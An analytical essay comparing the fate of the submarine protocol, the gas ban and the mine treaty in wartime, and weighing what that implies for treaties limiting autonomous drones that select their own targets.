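In 1930 the main naval powers agreed in London that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. They repeated the rule in a 1936 protocol, which Germany joined that year. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a U-boat sank the liner Athenia without warning, against its orders. Germany then gradually lifted its restrictions over the following months. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

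Neither country was close to defeat at the time. The rule failed because a submarine had to surface to obey it, which gave up the concealment that made it useful. Obeying the rule also became dangerous because British merchant ships carried guns and had instructions to report submarines and, if possible, ram them. The judges at Nuremberg found that Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but did not base his sentence on this, because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way.

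A rule that a person must approve each attack has the same weakness as the submarine protocol, which put the side that followed it at a disadvantage once merchant ships were armed. Approval needs a radio link, so under jamming, the side that kept to the rule would lose more drones and hit fewer targets.

The ban on gas worked better. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of chemical weapons in war, though many states reserved the right to retaliate with them. The main European powers did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War, and Germany kept its nerve agents in storage even when it was losing. But Italy, which had ratified the protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 while it was winning. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the law to restrain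 the European powers.

Fear of retaliation would protect a rule on autonomous weapons less well than a rule on gas. Gas leaves recognizable injuries, but the wreck of a drone seldom shows whether a person or a program chose the target. A victim who cannot prove a violation has trouble justifying retaliation or getting other states to support it.

The treaty against anti-personnel mines is a more recent test. A country that withdraws while at war remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine, short of soldiers and under attack, announced in 2025 that it would suspend the treaty's operation anyway. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which were at peace but feared Russia, gave notice of withdrawal that year.

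A treaty restrains a leader mainly through the threat of later penalties, such as sanctions or a trial. A leader who takes desperate risks because defeat would ruin him anyway can disregard that threat, though his officers might refuse an order that would make them war criminals. A losing state that depends on foreign weapons also has to keep its suppliers' support. Ukraine's suppliers could insist on limits for autonomous weapons, and they have more influence over it than a court would. North Korea, or a Russia facing defeat, would have less of this support to lose.

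A country that destroys its poison gas before a war would need months or years to replace it, even if it went back on its promise to disarm. A ban on drones that select their own targets would not create that delay, because an army could enable the capability with a software update on the first day of fighting.

A treaty has a better chance in a standoff between nuclear powers that are not yet at war, because each can still gain from the other's restraint. If one of their boats fires by mistake, the agreed limits on area and scale could keep the damage small enough for the other government to believe it was a mistake.
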